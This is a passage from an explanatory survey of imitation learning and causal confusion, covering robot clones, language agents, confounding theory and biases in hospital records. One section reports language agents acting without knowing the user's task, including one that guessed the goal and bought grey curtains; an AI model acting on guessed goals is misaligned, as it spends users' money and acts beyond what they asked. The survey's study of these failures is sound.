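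When they repeated some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and other networks, plain cloning gave reasonable results. On the standard benchmarks, it averaged −107.8 in MountainCar, compared with the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 with the hopping robot, compared with the expert's 3,554. They concede that if an unrecorded factor (a hidden confounder) influenced the expert, clones would do badly even with unlimited data.

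The two sides also recommend different remedies. Spencer and colleagues keep all the columns and change the weights of the rows. They run the clone in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and train it again with each row weighted by

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{clone}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

the frequency of situation $s$ in the clone's runs divided by its frequency in the expert's. A clone that often ends up in a situation the expert rarely met then pays more attention to the few rows that cover it. The expert doesn't have to answer any questions, but must have visited every situation that the clone will reach.

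Much of the argument for plain cloning depends on the data "covering every situation". Logs recorded at the plant under the permit would never include a night with the sign off, however many nights they covered, so they could not separate the effect of the sign from that of the clock. Three experiments would help decide which interpretation fits a given failure.

One test is to add data that cover more situations. If the failure fades, the log covered too few situations, and if it persists, an unrecorded cause becomes more likely. In De Haan and colleagues' experiments, some clones caught up when given more demonstrations and others did not.

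Another test is to change the suspect feature and look at the clone's first decision, before its own actions can have affected anything. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports such a test on three leading vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the training recordings for a fast-food packing task, two burgers always lay on the table at the start, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. The operator therefore always packed the fries when one burger was left on the table. When the test began with only one burger and the same instruction, the models skipped the burger and went straight for the fries.

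Feedback cannot explain that error, because the robot had not yet acted. The weaker claim that the training data did not cover the situation still holds, because no recording began with one burger. The models had all the information they needed, but they had learned to infer progress from the number of burgers left.

The third experiment tests whether teaching the clone the correct feature directly is enough. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tried this with a simulated robot that enters a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change with each attempt. The robot has to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed, so they trained its vision network to output that number. The network became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate dropped from 56% to 19%.

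Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is that the recordings cover too few of the possible histories, which supports Spencer and colleagues. Their solution is to show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that many different histories look alike. On real robots, this achieved a 70% higher success rate than the best alternative. It works because the designer tells the system what kind of moment matters. That is causal knowledge about the task, so the two readings differ less in practice than in theory.

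### Recent robots and language agents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the mask idea to ACT, a modern robot policy. In simulation, a two-armed robot picks up a red cube and passes it from one arm to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places on the table. Removing them cut ACT's success rate from 89% to 23%, but cut that of Causal-ACT, the version with masks, only from 96% to 82%.

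This may not be causal confusion in the strict sense. The six cubes never moved, so their presence alone could not have predicted which action to take. ACT may have used them as landmarks for finding the red cube, or it may never have learned to interpret a picture of an empty table. Choosing the mask accounts for only part of the gain, because a random mask gave 48%. Training ACT on scenes with varying numbers of extra cubes gave between 34% and 91%, depending on how often those scenes resembled the test. That approach works well if the engineer can guess what will change.

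Clones of people who were following instructions can also ignore the instructions. If the scene nearly always determines what the person does next, a model can predict the action from the picture alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, try to remove this habit by running the model with and without the instruction. The movement it proposes without the instruction, $v_0$, shows what the scene alone suggests. They take the movement proposed with the instruction, $v$, remove the part that points in the direction of $v_0$, and strengthen what is left:

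$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \gamma\left(v - \frac{\langle v, v_0\rangle}{\lVert v_0\rVert^2}\, v_0\right).$$

A related correction acts on the model's internal features. Zhang and colleagues built CofactVLA by adding this correction to π0.5, then compared the two models in four tasks on a real robot arm, with about 100 demonstrations and 100 trials per task. In familiar surroundings, π0.5 succeeded in 71.0% of trials and CofactVLA in 90.8%. In unfamiliar surroundings, the rates were 23.5% and 75.8%. On one task, moving a tennis ball between plates, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% in familiar surroundings to 0% in unfamiliar ones.

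That collapse shows how fragile π0.5 was, but the new background may only have interfered with its vision. Better evidence about following instructions comes from a task in familiar surroundings, where the robot had to pick out a red cube from among distracting objects. π0.5 succeeded 31% of the time and CofactVLA 88%. These differences barely showed on a standard simulated benchmark, where the baseline scored 97.0% and the full method 98.5%.

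Language agents, which read text and choose actions in software, have a similar weakness. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the user's task description with "xxxx" and left the rest unchanged. They tested five models in 400 situations from a simulated household, a science laboratory and a web shop, and told the models they could ask the user a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the context suggested a definite next step and 28.9% when some choice was still open. In one shop session, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it did not know the goal, reasoned that the user must want grey curtains because it had just selected grey, and bought them.

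Acting without a goal isn't always a mistake, since opening a cupboard to look inside serves many goals. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test during training. They kept the situation fixed, changed the task so the recorded action no longer suited it, and counted how often the model took that action anyway. In most settings, this rate rose as training on the recordings continued. Over the same period, the models attended less to the words of the task and more to the current observation. Making the model restate the task first did not fix the problem. For example, one model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

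Liu and colleagues' remedy compares the model's error in predicting the recorded response when given the original task ($L_{\text{same}}$) with its error when given a different one ($L_{\text{other}}$). Training penalises the model whenever $L_{\text{other}}/L_{\text{same}}$ falls below its initial value. For one mid-sized model, average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The substitute tasks had to resemble the originals; random ones gave almost no improvement.

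### When the clue tracked an old rule

The plant's clone can run without fault for years, because the clock perfectly predicts the right action while the permit lasts. A remedy that only corrects the clone's own mistakes would have nothing to correct in that time.

De Haan and colleagues' trial runs would fix the plant's clone only if they took place under the new conditions. In a simulator of the old plant, a policy that follows the sign and one that follows the clock earn the same reward, because they choose the same setting at every hour. A former operator can help sooner, by saying from memory what they would do at midnight with the sign off, even though the log contains no such night.

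Experiments with GAIL suggest that practice under the old conditions has limits. In GAIL, a policy practises in a simulator until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. De Haan and colleagues found that adding the previous action to the observations made no significant difference to GAIL's performance. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) kept the test conditions out of training, and GAIL's score with the hopping robot fell from 3,506 in the ordinary test to 579 in the test with the misleading action column. Having the policy compare possible moves before each one, using the reward function GAIL had inferred, raised the score to 1,717. This was still less than half the expert's 3,570, and results varied widely between runs.

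Rows from after the change are the best evidence, even if there are few of them. Suppose the log contains 1,000 nights under the permit and ten nights after it, when the operators ran on high. Going by the clock predicts the wrong setting on all ten later nights but is still right on 99% of nights overall, so an overall accuracy score would barely reflect the problem. An engineer who knows the date of the change can score the later nights separately and give them more weight in training. If there are none, the engineer can write a few by hand, keeping the hour the same but with the sign turned off, much as Liu and colleagues changed the task and kept the situation.

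A form field can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that under the ambulance service's district rule, dispatchers ticked a box marked "out of district" after passing over a nearer unit. The tick perfectly predicts which calls went to a unit farther away. But the box is still blank when the clone has to choose, so the clone always sends the nearest unit. This would have broken the old rule whenever the nearest unit was across the boundary. Once the rule is gone, it is the right choice, and the clone will pass its tests until the service starts using the box for something else.

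## Knowledge the expert had and the log does not

The dispatcher passed over unit 3 after hearing on the radio that it had a flat tyre. Unlogged knowledge is information like this, which the expert acted on but the log does not contain. The cooling plant's log recorded the sign that the operators followed, but no column in the dispatcher's log records the tyre. Clinicians also act on impressions they never write down, and people who write training answers for language models may have information the models lack.

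The tyre is a hidden confounder because it changed the dispatcher's choice and would also have changed unit 3's arrival time. Hidden confounding is the one case in which Spencer and colleagues concede that more data won't help.

### Hidden from the learner, or hidden from everyone

Some unrecorded factors were hidden from the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat the two kinds separately and illustrate them with airline fares. The airline's staff set profit margins using what they know about seasons and events, which the data omit. The fare that customers pay also moves with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin. In symbols, the recorded action at time $t$ is

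$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert could see, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is a shock that nobody could see, with an average of zero.

Suppose one fare rises by $40 because the staff expect a festival, and another rises by $40 because fuel costs jumped. They look the same in the log, but only the first was a decision. A good clone should raise fares for festivals but not treat the fuel increase as something the staff chose.

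Memory helps a learner with the festival because bookings pick up over several weeks, so the recent record partly reveals what the staff knew. But memory does harm in the case of the fuel shock. High fuel costs also raised last week's fare, so last week's fare predicts this week's, and a clone with memory learns to keep fares high because they were high before.

Shao and colleagues therefore use the older part of the record to separate the two. They assume that a shock fades within $k$ steps. Anything recorded more than $k$ steps ago is then unrelated to the present shock, but it still helps to predict the present situation. (Economists call such a variable an instrument.) Let $h_t$ be the record up to now and $h_{t-k}$ the record up to $k$ steps ago. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

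$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

The shocks average out across cases with the same older record, so the policy's actions must match the logged ones on average across those cases. In practice, the algorithm first learns to generate the latest $k$ steps from the older record, then fits the policy to these generated histories instead of the real ones.

In a simulated ticket market, with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each, a plain clone and a clone with memory both performed close to a random policy. A method that removed the shocks but ignored the seasons did better, and the combined method did best. Its advantage shrank as the shocks lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps, it did about as well as the method that ignored the seasons, because demand changed roughly every 30 steps and a record 20 steps old contained little information about current demand.

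The method requires shocks that simply add to the action, and someone has to supply $k$, which one generally can't confirm from the data. Shao and colleagues warn that the method won't suit some settings, particularly healthcare.

### The tiger and the treasure

A different problem arises when the expert had knowledge that the learner would need to go and find out. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows this by adapting a classic puzzle. There are two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and meeting the tiger gives a reward of −100. Before opening a door, a player can listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that listening always reveals the right door and that later rewards count in full.

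The expert already knows where the tiger is, opens the other door and earns 10 every time. The log therefore shows door 1 about half the time, door 2 the other half, and no listening at all. A clone reproduces this by picking a door at random:

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times (-100) = -45.$$

A player who listens first earns $10 - 1 = 9$. The clone can't learn to do this from any number of demonstrations, because the expert never had a reason to listen.

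Adding rewards to the log would make things worse. Every door the expert opened had gold behind it, so offline reinforcement learning would estimate that opening either door is worth 10, when opening one blindly is worth −45. Pessimism would not correct this, since the log has plenty of rows for both doors. It would even steer the learner away from listening, which has no rows. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives an example of the same error with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices always increase sales.

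A more practical case from Vuorio and colleagues is a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. People reach for a fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure whether a fruit is ripe, it should turn the fruit round and look at the other side. People don't demonstrate this because they can judge ripeness by touch.

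Vuorio and colleagues use the demonstrations to infer which outcomes the expert wanted, and they have the designer assume a penalty for exploring. The learner then computes the best policy for someone who doesn't know where the tiger is. One reliable listen would raise the expected reward by 55 compared with guessing, so listening is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 55. The log doesn't show whether the penalty is 1 or 60, and Vuorio and colleagues say the problem has no solution without an assumption about it.

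The results depended heavily on how rewarding listening was made to look. When it looked almost as rewarding as gold, the learner listened more and found the treasure more often. When the two looked equally rewarding, the learner listened forever and never opened a door. The designer also had to specify in advance where exploring was allowed, which is easy with two doors but much harder in an orchard.

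### A test for whether imitation can work

A policy cloned from an expert's log can still work when the log omits something the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for when the omission makes cloning fail. Its first example is drone footage of a motorway, which shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that the drivers could see.

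In the simplest version, every quantity is 0 or 1. Let $Z$ be the recorded positions and speeds, $L$ the tail light of the car in front, $X$ the driver's choice to accelerate or not, and $Y$ the reward. The light is on half the time, independently of $Z$. The right choice is to accelerate when $Z$ and $L$ are equal and to hold back when they differ. The driver sees both and always gets a reward of 1. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time for each value of $Z$, so a clone chooses at random and averages 0.5, which is the best any policy that uses only $Z$ can do.

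The general test uses a diagram of causes and effects:

1. Draw an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences, including the factors missing from the log.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
3. Look for a set of features, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. Blocking means that once those features are fixed, no connection between the two is left.

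Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a set exists, a learner that copies how often the expert took each action, given those features, will match the expert's reward. They also prove that without one, no method that uses only the diagram and the log can guarantee a match. In the motorway example, the path runs from the action back to the tail light and then to the reward, and nothing in the footage blocks it.

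By the same test, the flat tyre leaves an open path, because it influences the choice of unit and, separately, how long unit 3 would take. But suppose two equally good crews are equally near, and the dispatcher sends one of them to return a favour. The favour influences only the choice, so it leaves no open path. A clone would choose between the crews at random, in the same proportions as the dispatcher, and patients would wait just as long on average.

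Someone has to draw the diagram, and they can't tell from the footage whether drivers watch tail lights. A failed test means that the diagram alone doesn't guarantee imitation is possible, but Zhang and colleagues show that the particular numbers in a log sometimes make it possible anyway. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) add in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that a hidden factor may matter only some of the time. In their example, the log omits speed limits, but a clone can still match the expert in heavy traffic, where the limit doesn't affect how fast anyone drives. Accounting for such exceptions makes it NP-hard in general to decide whether imitation is possible, whereas the original test is quick to run.

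### Working out the context over time

So far the learner has had one chance to act. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that robots often succeed with less information than their teachers, despite the negative theorems. Their explanation is that many tasks involve repeated decisions, and the consequences of the early ones reveal what the expert knew. They prove that a learner with memory can eventually match the expert's average reward under four conditions:

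- The hidden context stays the same throughout an episode.
- The history eventually reveals it.
- The learner can recover from its early mistakes.
- During training, the learner can practise in the environment or ask the expert what to do in situations it has reached itself.

Plain cloning doesn't meet the last condition, and a small experiment by Swamy and colleagues shows why this matters. One of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal of "right" or "wrong" that is sometimes mistaken. The experiment ran learners for 2,000 pulls, with different error rates for the expert and the signal. The learner that treated its past pulls as its own matched the expert at every setting except the one where the signal was pure noise. The learner that treated them as the expert's matched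 the expert at some settings and failed at others, and a small change in either error rate could determine which happened. Where it failed, it chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it had a one-in-five chance of being right.

The two learners differ by a single factor in Bayes' rule. Write $c$ for the correct lever, $a_i$ for the lever pulled at step $i$ and $o_i$ for the signal. With every lever equally likely at first, the beliefs after a history $h$ are

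$$p_{\text{clone}}(c \mid h) \propto \prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, P(o_i \mid a_i, c), \qquad p_{\text{practised}}(c \mid h) \propto \prod_i P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

The extra factor $\pi_E(a_i \mid c)$ is right for the expert's pulls, which carry information about the correct lever, but not for the learner's own.

Suppose the expert pulls the right lever 96% of the time and each of the other four levers 1% of the time, while the signal is right 80% of the time. The clone pulls lever 1 by chance and the signal is "wrong". The clone gives lever 1 a weight of $0.96 \times 0.2 = 0.192$ and each other lever $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$, which makes it 86% confident in lever 1. Without the first factor in each product, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and confidence in lever 1 drops to 6%. Each further pull of lever 1 makes the clone more confident in it, even if the signal is "wrong" every time.

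A less reliable expert would mislead the clone less. If the expert were right only 40% of the time, the same calculation would give the clone 14% confidence in lever 1, so it would probably try another lever. This agrees with the experiment, in which cloning worked over a wider range of signal errors when the expert made more mistakes.

Repeating the first lever is another example of the copycat problem, this time because the learner lacks information. Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its score sharply. DAgger, which keeps asking the expert, did not decline as sharply.

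The conditions exclude some important cases. A tyre stays flat for the rest of the shift, and a late arrival would reveal it, but the patient who waited can't get the time back. In the tiger problem, the first mistake ends the game. A learner that imitates what the expert would do, given the learner's current beliefs, also opens a door at random, because an expert with any belief about the tiger never listens. With an old log, practice usually requires a simulator.

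### An expert who can see the future

Some knowledge appears in the history only when it is too late to use. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, studied this with a simulated clinic. On a typical day, about 75 routine and 25 urgent patients call one after another to request appointments with four physicians, and the urgent ones tend to call late. The clinic must accept or refuse each patient immediately. The penalty is 200 for refusing an urgent patient and 50 for refusing a routine one, with smaller penalties for assigning a patient to a physician they didn't prefer.

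The experts were optimisation programs given different information about future calls. One was given every future call, one a single forecast, and one 30 possible futures. Each labelled about 400,000 decisions for a small neural network to copy. The table shows average costs over 1,000 test days.

| What the expert knew about later calls | Expert's own cost | Clone's cost | Clone's cost with DAgger |
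|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,299 | 2,137 | 1,957 |
| One forecast | – | 1,962 | 1,943 |
| 30 possible futures | 1,647 | 1,679 | 1,674 |

The expert that saw every call in advance performed best, but its clone performed worst. The expert refused 1.2% of urgent patients, while its clone refused 15%. When the expert gave a routine patient one of the last free slots, it knew that no urgent patient would need it. The clone saw only that the expert often filled its last slots. The expert that weighed 30 possible futures had to keep some slots in reserve, and its clone could copy that habit because it didn't depend on information the clone lacked.

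Interactive training cut the cost of the worst clone by 8.5% and the costs of the others by less than 1%. The improvement came from giving the program new situations to solve. The clone still remained far behind the one that learned from 30 futures, because it couldn't learn from practice who would call that afternoon.

This also matters when choosing among human logs. If supervisors correct the dispatch log at the end of each shift, after they know how every call turned out, the corrected log contains better decisions, but a dispatcher trained on it may perform worse. The original entries, including the mistakes, at least show what a person did with the information available at the time.

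### When the mix of hidden contexts changes

The graphical test assumes that the learner will act in the same world that produced the log. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, the expert saw a context that the log omits, and the learner will see it too once deployed. An ambulance service might be in this position if it has recently begun to record how ill each caller is. But some contexts may be more common now than when the log was made, and nobody knows by how much.

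In a simple example, patients are either stable or critical, and crews are either basic or advanced. The "match" rule sends basic crews to stable patients and advanced crews to critical ones, and the "mismatch" rule does the opposite. The log records only which crew went out.

| Rule | Share of stable patients | Basic crews in the log | Advanced crews in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 80% | 80% | 20% |
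| Mismatch | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The logs are identical. A person can immediately tell which rule is sensible, but only because they know what the crews are for, which a learner without a reward function does not know.

The usual imitation methods try to reproduce the log's frequencies. Suppose the expert followed "match" when 80% of patients were stable, but only 20% are stable today. The learner must now send basic crews to the critical patients to keep sending them to 80% of calls, so it gets every call wrong even though it reproduces the log's frequencies perfectly.

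Tennenholtz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this can happen under very general conditions. The theorem assumes that the context doesn't affect which situation comes next, that there are at least as many contexts as actions, and that the reward and the old mix of contexts are unknown. Under these assumptions, there are always two expert policies that could have produced the same log, each the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another. They call the result catastrophic imitation.

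The problem also appeared in a simulated recommender system, where the learner had 100 recorded sessions from an expert that knew each user's interests. The learner reached the optimal score when the mix of users stayed the same, but its score fell as the mix moved away from the original. When the mix was fully reversed, the learner ended with a catastrophic policy, though it still appeared to be doing well by its own training measure.

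The theorem allows the mix to change by any amount, but an owner can often rule out extreme changes. If 70% of patients are stable today, the odds of a stable patient are 7 to 3. "Match" implies that the old odds were 4 to 1, which differ from today's by a factor of about 1.7. "Mismatch" implies old odds of 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of more than 9. An owner who is confident that the odds haven't changed ninefold can reject "mismatch" without knowing anything about medicine. Tennenholtz and colleagues analyse limits of this kind on the odds. The evidence for a limit has to come from outside the log, for example from hospital admissions in the same years. Even knowing the old mix exactly doesn't always identify the rule, because with equal numbers of stable and critical patients both rules send out each crew half the time.

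Their Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, in which the context may change what happens next but not the reward. They state that any policy that reproduces the log's frequencies of situations and actions is optimal if every context that occurs now also occurred in the log. Such a policy earns as much as the expert did, because the reward depends only on those frequencies. They tested this in a grid of four rooms, where the hidden context included the position of the walls. Changing how often each layout occurred made little difference, since the learner could see the walls when it acted.

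However, matching the expert's reward is optimal only if conditions haven't become easier, and the theorem as stated omits this requirement. Suppose that half the days in a log were snowy and no ambulance could arrive on time, so the dispatcher sent the slow unit and kept the fast one in reserve. On clear days, the dispatcher sent the fast unit, and it always arrived on time. In summer, a policy that sends the fast unit on alternate days reproduces the log exactly, but only half of its arrivals are on time when all of them could be.

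If the learner can measure the reward, it can still make use of the log after the mix has changed. Tennenholtz and colleagues do this with corrective trajectory sampling, which gives more weight to some recorded episodes than to others. Let $d^\pi$ be the frequencies of situations and actions under the learner's policy, $d^w$ the frequencies in the log after weighting its episodes by $w$, and $D$ a measure of the difference between them. The learner then solves

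$$\max_\pi \Big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \lambda \min_w D(d^\pi, d^w) \Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the log counts. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, tries several random sets of weights, keeps the one that brings the log closest to what the policy did, and updates the policy. It weights whole episodes because the context is constant within each one, so changing the weights changes the mix of contexts even though nobody can see them.

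In the ambulance example with 20% stable patients, "match" sends basic crews 20% of the time. Comparing it with the original log would penalise this, because the log has basic crews 80% of the time. Giving less weight to the episodes with basic crews removes the penalty. "Mismatch" also avoids the penalty, but it earns no reward, so the learner drops it.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure converges to an optimal policy, but they don't prove that the log speeds up learning. They tested this by training simulated care robots to feed, wash and dress patients and give them drinks, after changing the patients' mix of body sizes, impairments and preferences. In all four tasks, robots that used the log learned better policies than robots that had only the reward, and correcting for the changed mix often improved the policies further. An ambulance service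 with no simulator and no agreed measure of success can't use this method, so it would have to look for other records of who was calling when the log was made.

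## What hospital records teach a learner

Hospital records are among the best-studied expert logs. Researchers have worked on the same few databases for decades and have traced several odd patterns in them to how doctors worked at the time.

In an early case from the mid-1990s, an American project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks predicted best, but a less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

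### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The low death rate recorded for patients with asthma would still have been a dangerous reason to send anyone home. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know how likely a patient with asthma is to die if sent home, $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{home}))$. The records gave $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$, the risk under the care these patients received. Suppose 9% die after prompt intensive care and 30% would die if sent home. A model trained on the records would put the risk at 9% and recommend sending these patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

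The model made this mistake because it predicted the outcome without taking the treatment into account. Behavioural cloning would have avoided it, because a model trained to copy the doctors would have sent asthmatics to intensive care, as they did.

The researchers knew how to repair the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have recommended keeping them at home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each factor a single weight. The regression also treated asthma as protective, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

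For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, date these records to July 1987 through December 1988. The newer model adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

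Each factor $x_j$ has its own curve $f_j$, which a doctor can look at, and a few pairs of factors have a joint term. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.857 on unseen patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

The asthma effect was still there, and Lengerich and colleagues estimate that asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, which would reduce an average patient's risk of death from 10.9% to 8.9%. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

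An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Medical experts have to choose the size of the redrawn term, because it can't be estimated from the records. The edited model will probably also score worse on held-out patients, since the asthmatics among them went to intensive care too.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds that the unedited model is fine for a health insurer, which only wants to forecast deaths under existing care. Caruana also advises keeping suspicious columns during training and editing what the model learned from them afterwards. Without the asthma column, a related one such as wheezing could pick up part of the same pattern, and nobody would think to check it.

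### Jumps at round numbers

Caruana also warns in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. For example, a treatment protocol may start when a blood measurement reaches 3.5, even though kidneys don't suddenly get worse at that value.

The pneumonia model's age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 changed people's activity and health insurance, and that doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently. They concede that the jump at 86 may be an artefact of the model. Neither age is a round number, so this is weak evidence for the rule.

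To test the idea systematically, Lengerich and colleagues first simulated an illness whose untreated risk rises smoothly with a blood measurement. If doctors always start treatment at a fixed threshold, and the threshold is too high, the death rate climbs up to the threshold and then drops sharply. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sharp drop, and patients with moderately bad results die more often than patients with very bad ones. Lengerich and colleagues then searched real mortality curves for both shapes.

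In the pneumonia records, the risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. The same study also compared three versions of MIMIC, a database covering three decades of intensive care at a single hospital.

| Measurement | Pattern in the death rate | From the oldest to the newest records |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker |
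| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 clearly remains |
| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L | Still present |
| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger |

Treatment records help explain the last two rows. Doctors give more water and electrolytes once sodium passes 150, and their use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. A learner that treated the creatinine curve as causal might withhold treatment to keep a patient's creatinine high.

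These data are observational, and sparse data may explain some of the jumps. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds cause extra deaths. But the table shows that a model trained on the oldest records would contain age effects that have since faded.

### What the timing of a test reveals

Hospital records also reflect doctors' judgement about when to order tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result.

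They then compared how well each test's result and its timing worked as predictors. Timing covered three things: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing did better than the result for 118 of those tests, or 68%.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the rate for patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, which was 93.0% for abnormally low counts and 91.4% for abnormally high ones. Doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered then is itself a sign that the patient is sick.

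Much of timing's advantage seems to come from the gap between tests. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, the result (or its "high" or "low" flag) was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day was best for 118. The hour is also predictive partly because early-morning tests are more common among hospital inpatients.

Agniel and colleagues argue that an order placed at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which appear nowhere else in the record. A learner that uses the time of the order therefore recovers some information that would otherwise be a hidden confounder. Agniel and colleagues recommend modelling this information instead of discarding it as noise.

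However, the hour of a test is informative only while the hospital keeps the same routine. If a laboratory moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, many fairly healthy patients would have tests at that hour, and a model trained on the older records would overestimate their risk. Agniel and colleagues say that such models need updating as hospital processes change.

A warning system that relies on doctors' orders may flag cases that doctors already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises this concern about the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes.

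Even choosing patients with complete records can bias a study. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical patients by the health grade that anaesthetists use. Seriously ill patients (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), so a researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will keep too many sick ones.

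### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used offline reinforcement learning to choose the doses of both. Their training data came from 17,083 patients in a version of MIMIC that covers 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

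The method works as follows:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and use 48 recorded variables to assign each step to one of 750 states.
2. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. Estimate from the records how often each action leads from one state to another.
4. Give a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and compute the policy with the highest expected reward.

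The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses that the AI Clinician recommended.

That result doesn't establish that the recommended doses save lives. Suppose 200 patients are in the same recorded state, and the dose makes no difference to any of them. Half are straightforward cases, of whom 10% die, and half are difficult ones, of whom 40% die. Doctors give the recommended dose to 80 of the straightforward patients but only 40 of the difficult ones, because they see something worrying at the bedside in many of the difficult patients. Of the 120 patients who receive the recommended dose, 24 die (20%), compared with 26 of the other 80 (32.5%), even though the dose has no effect on who dies.

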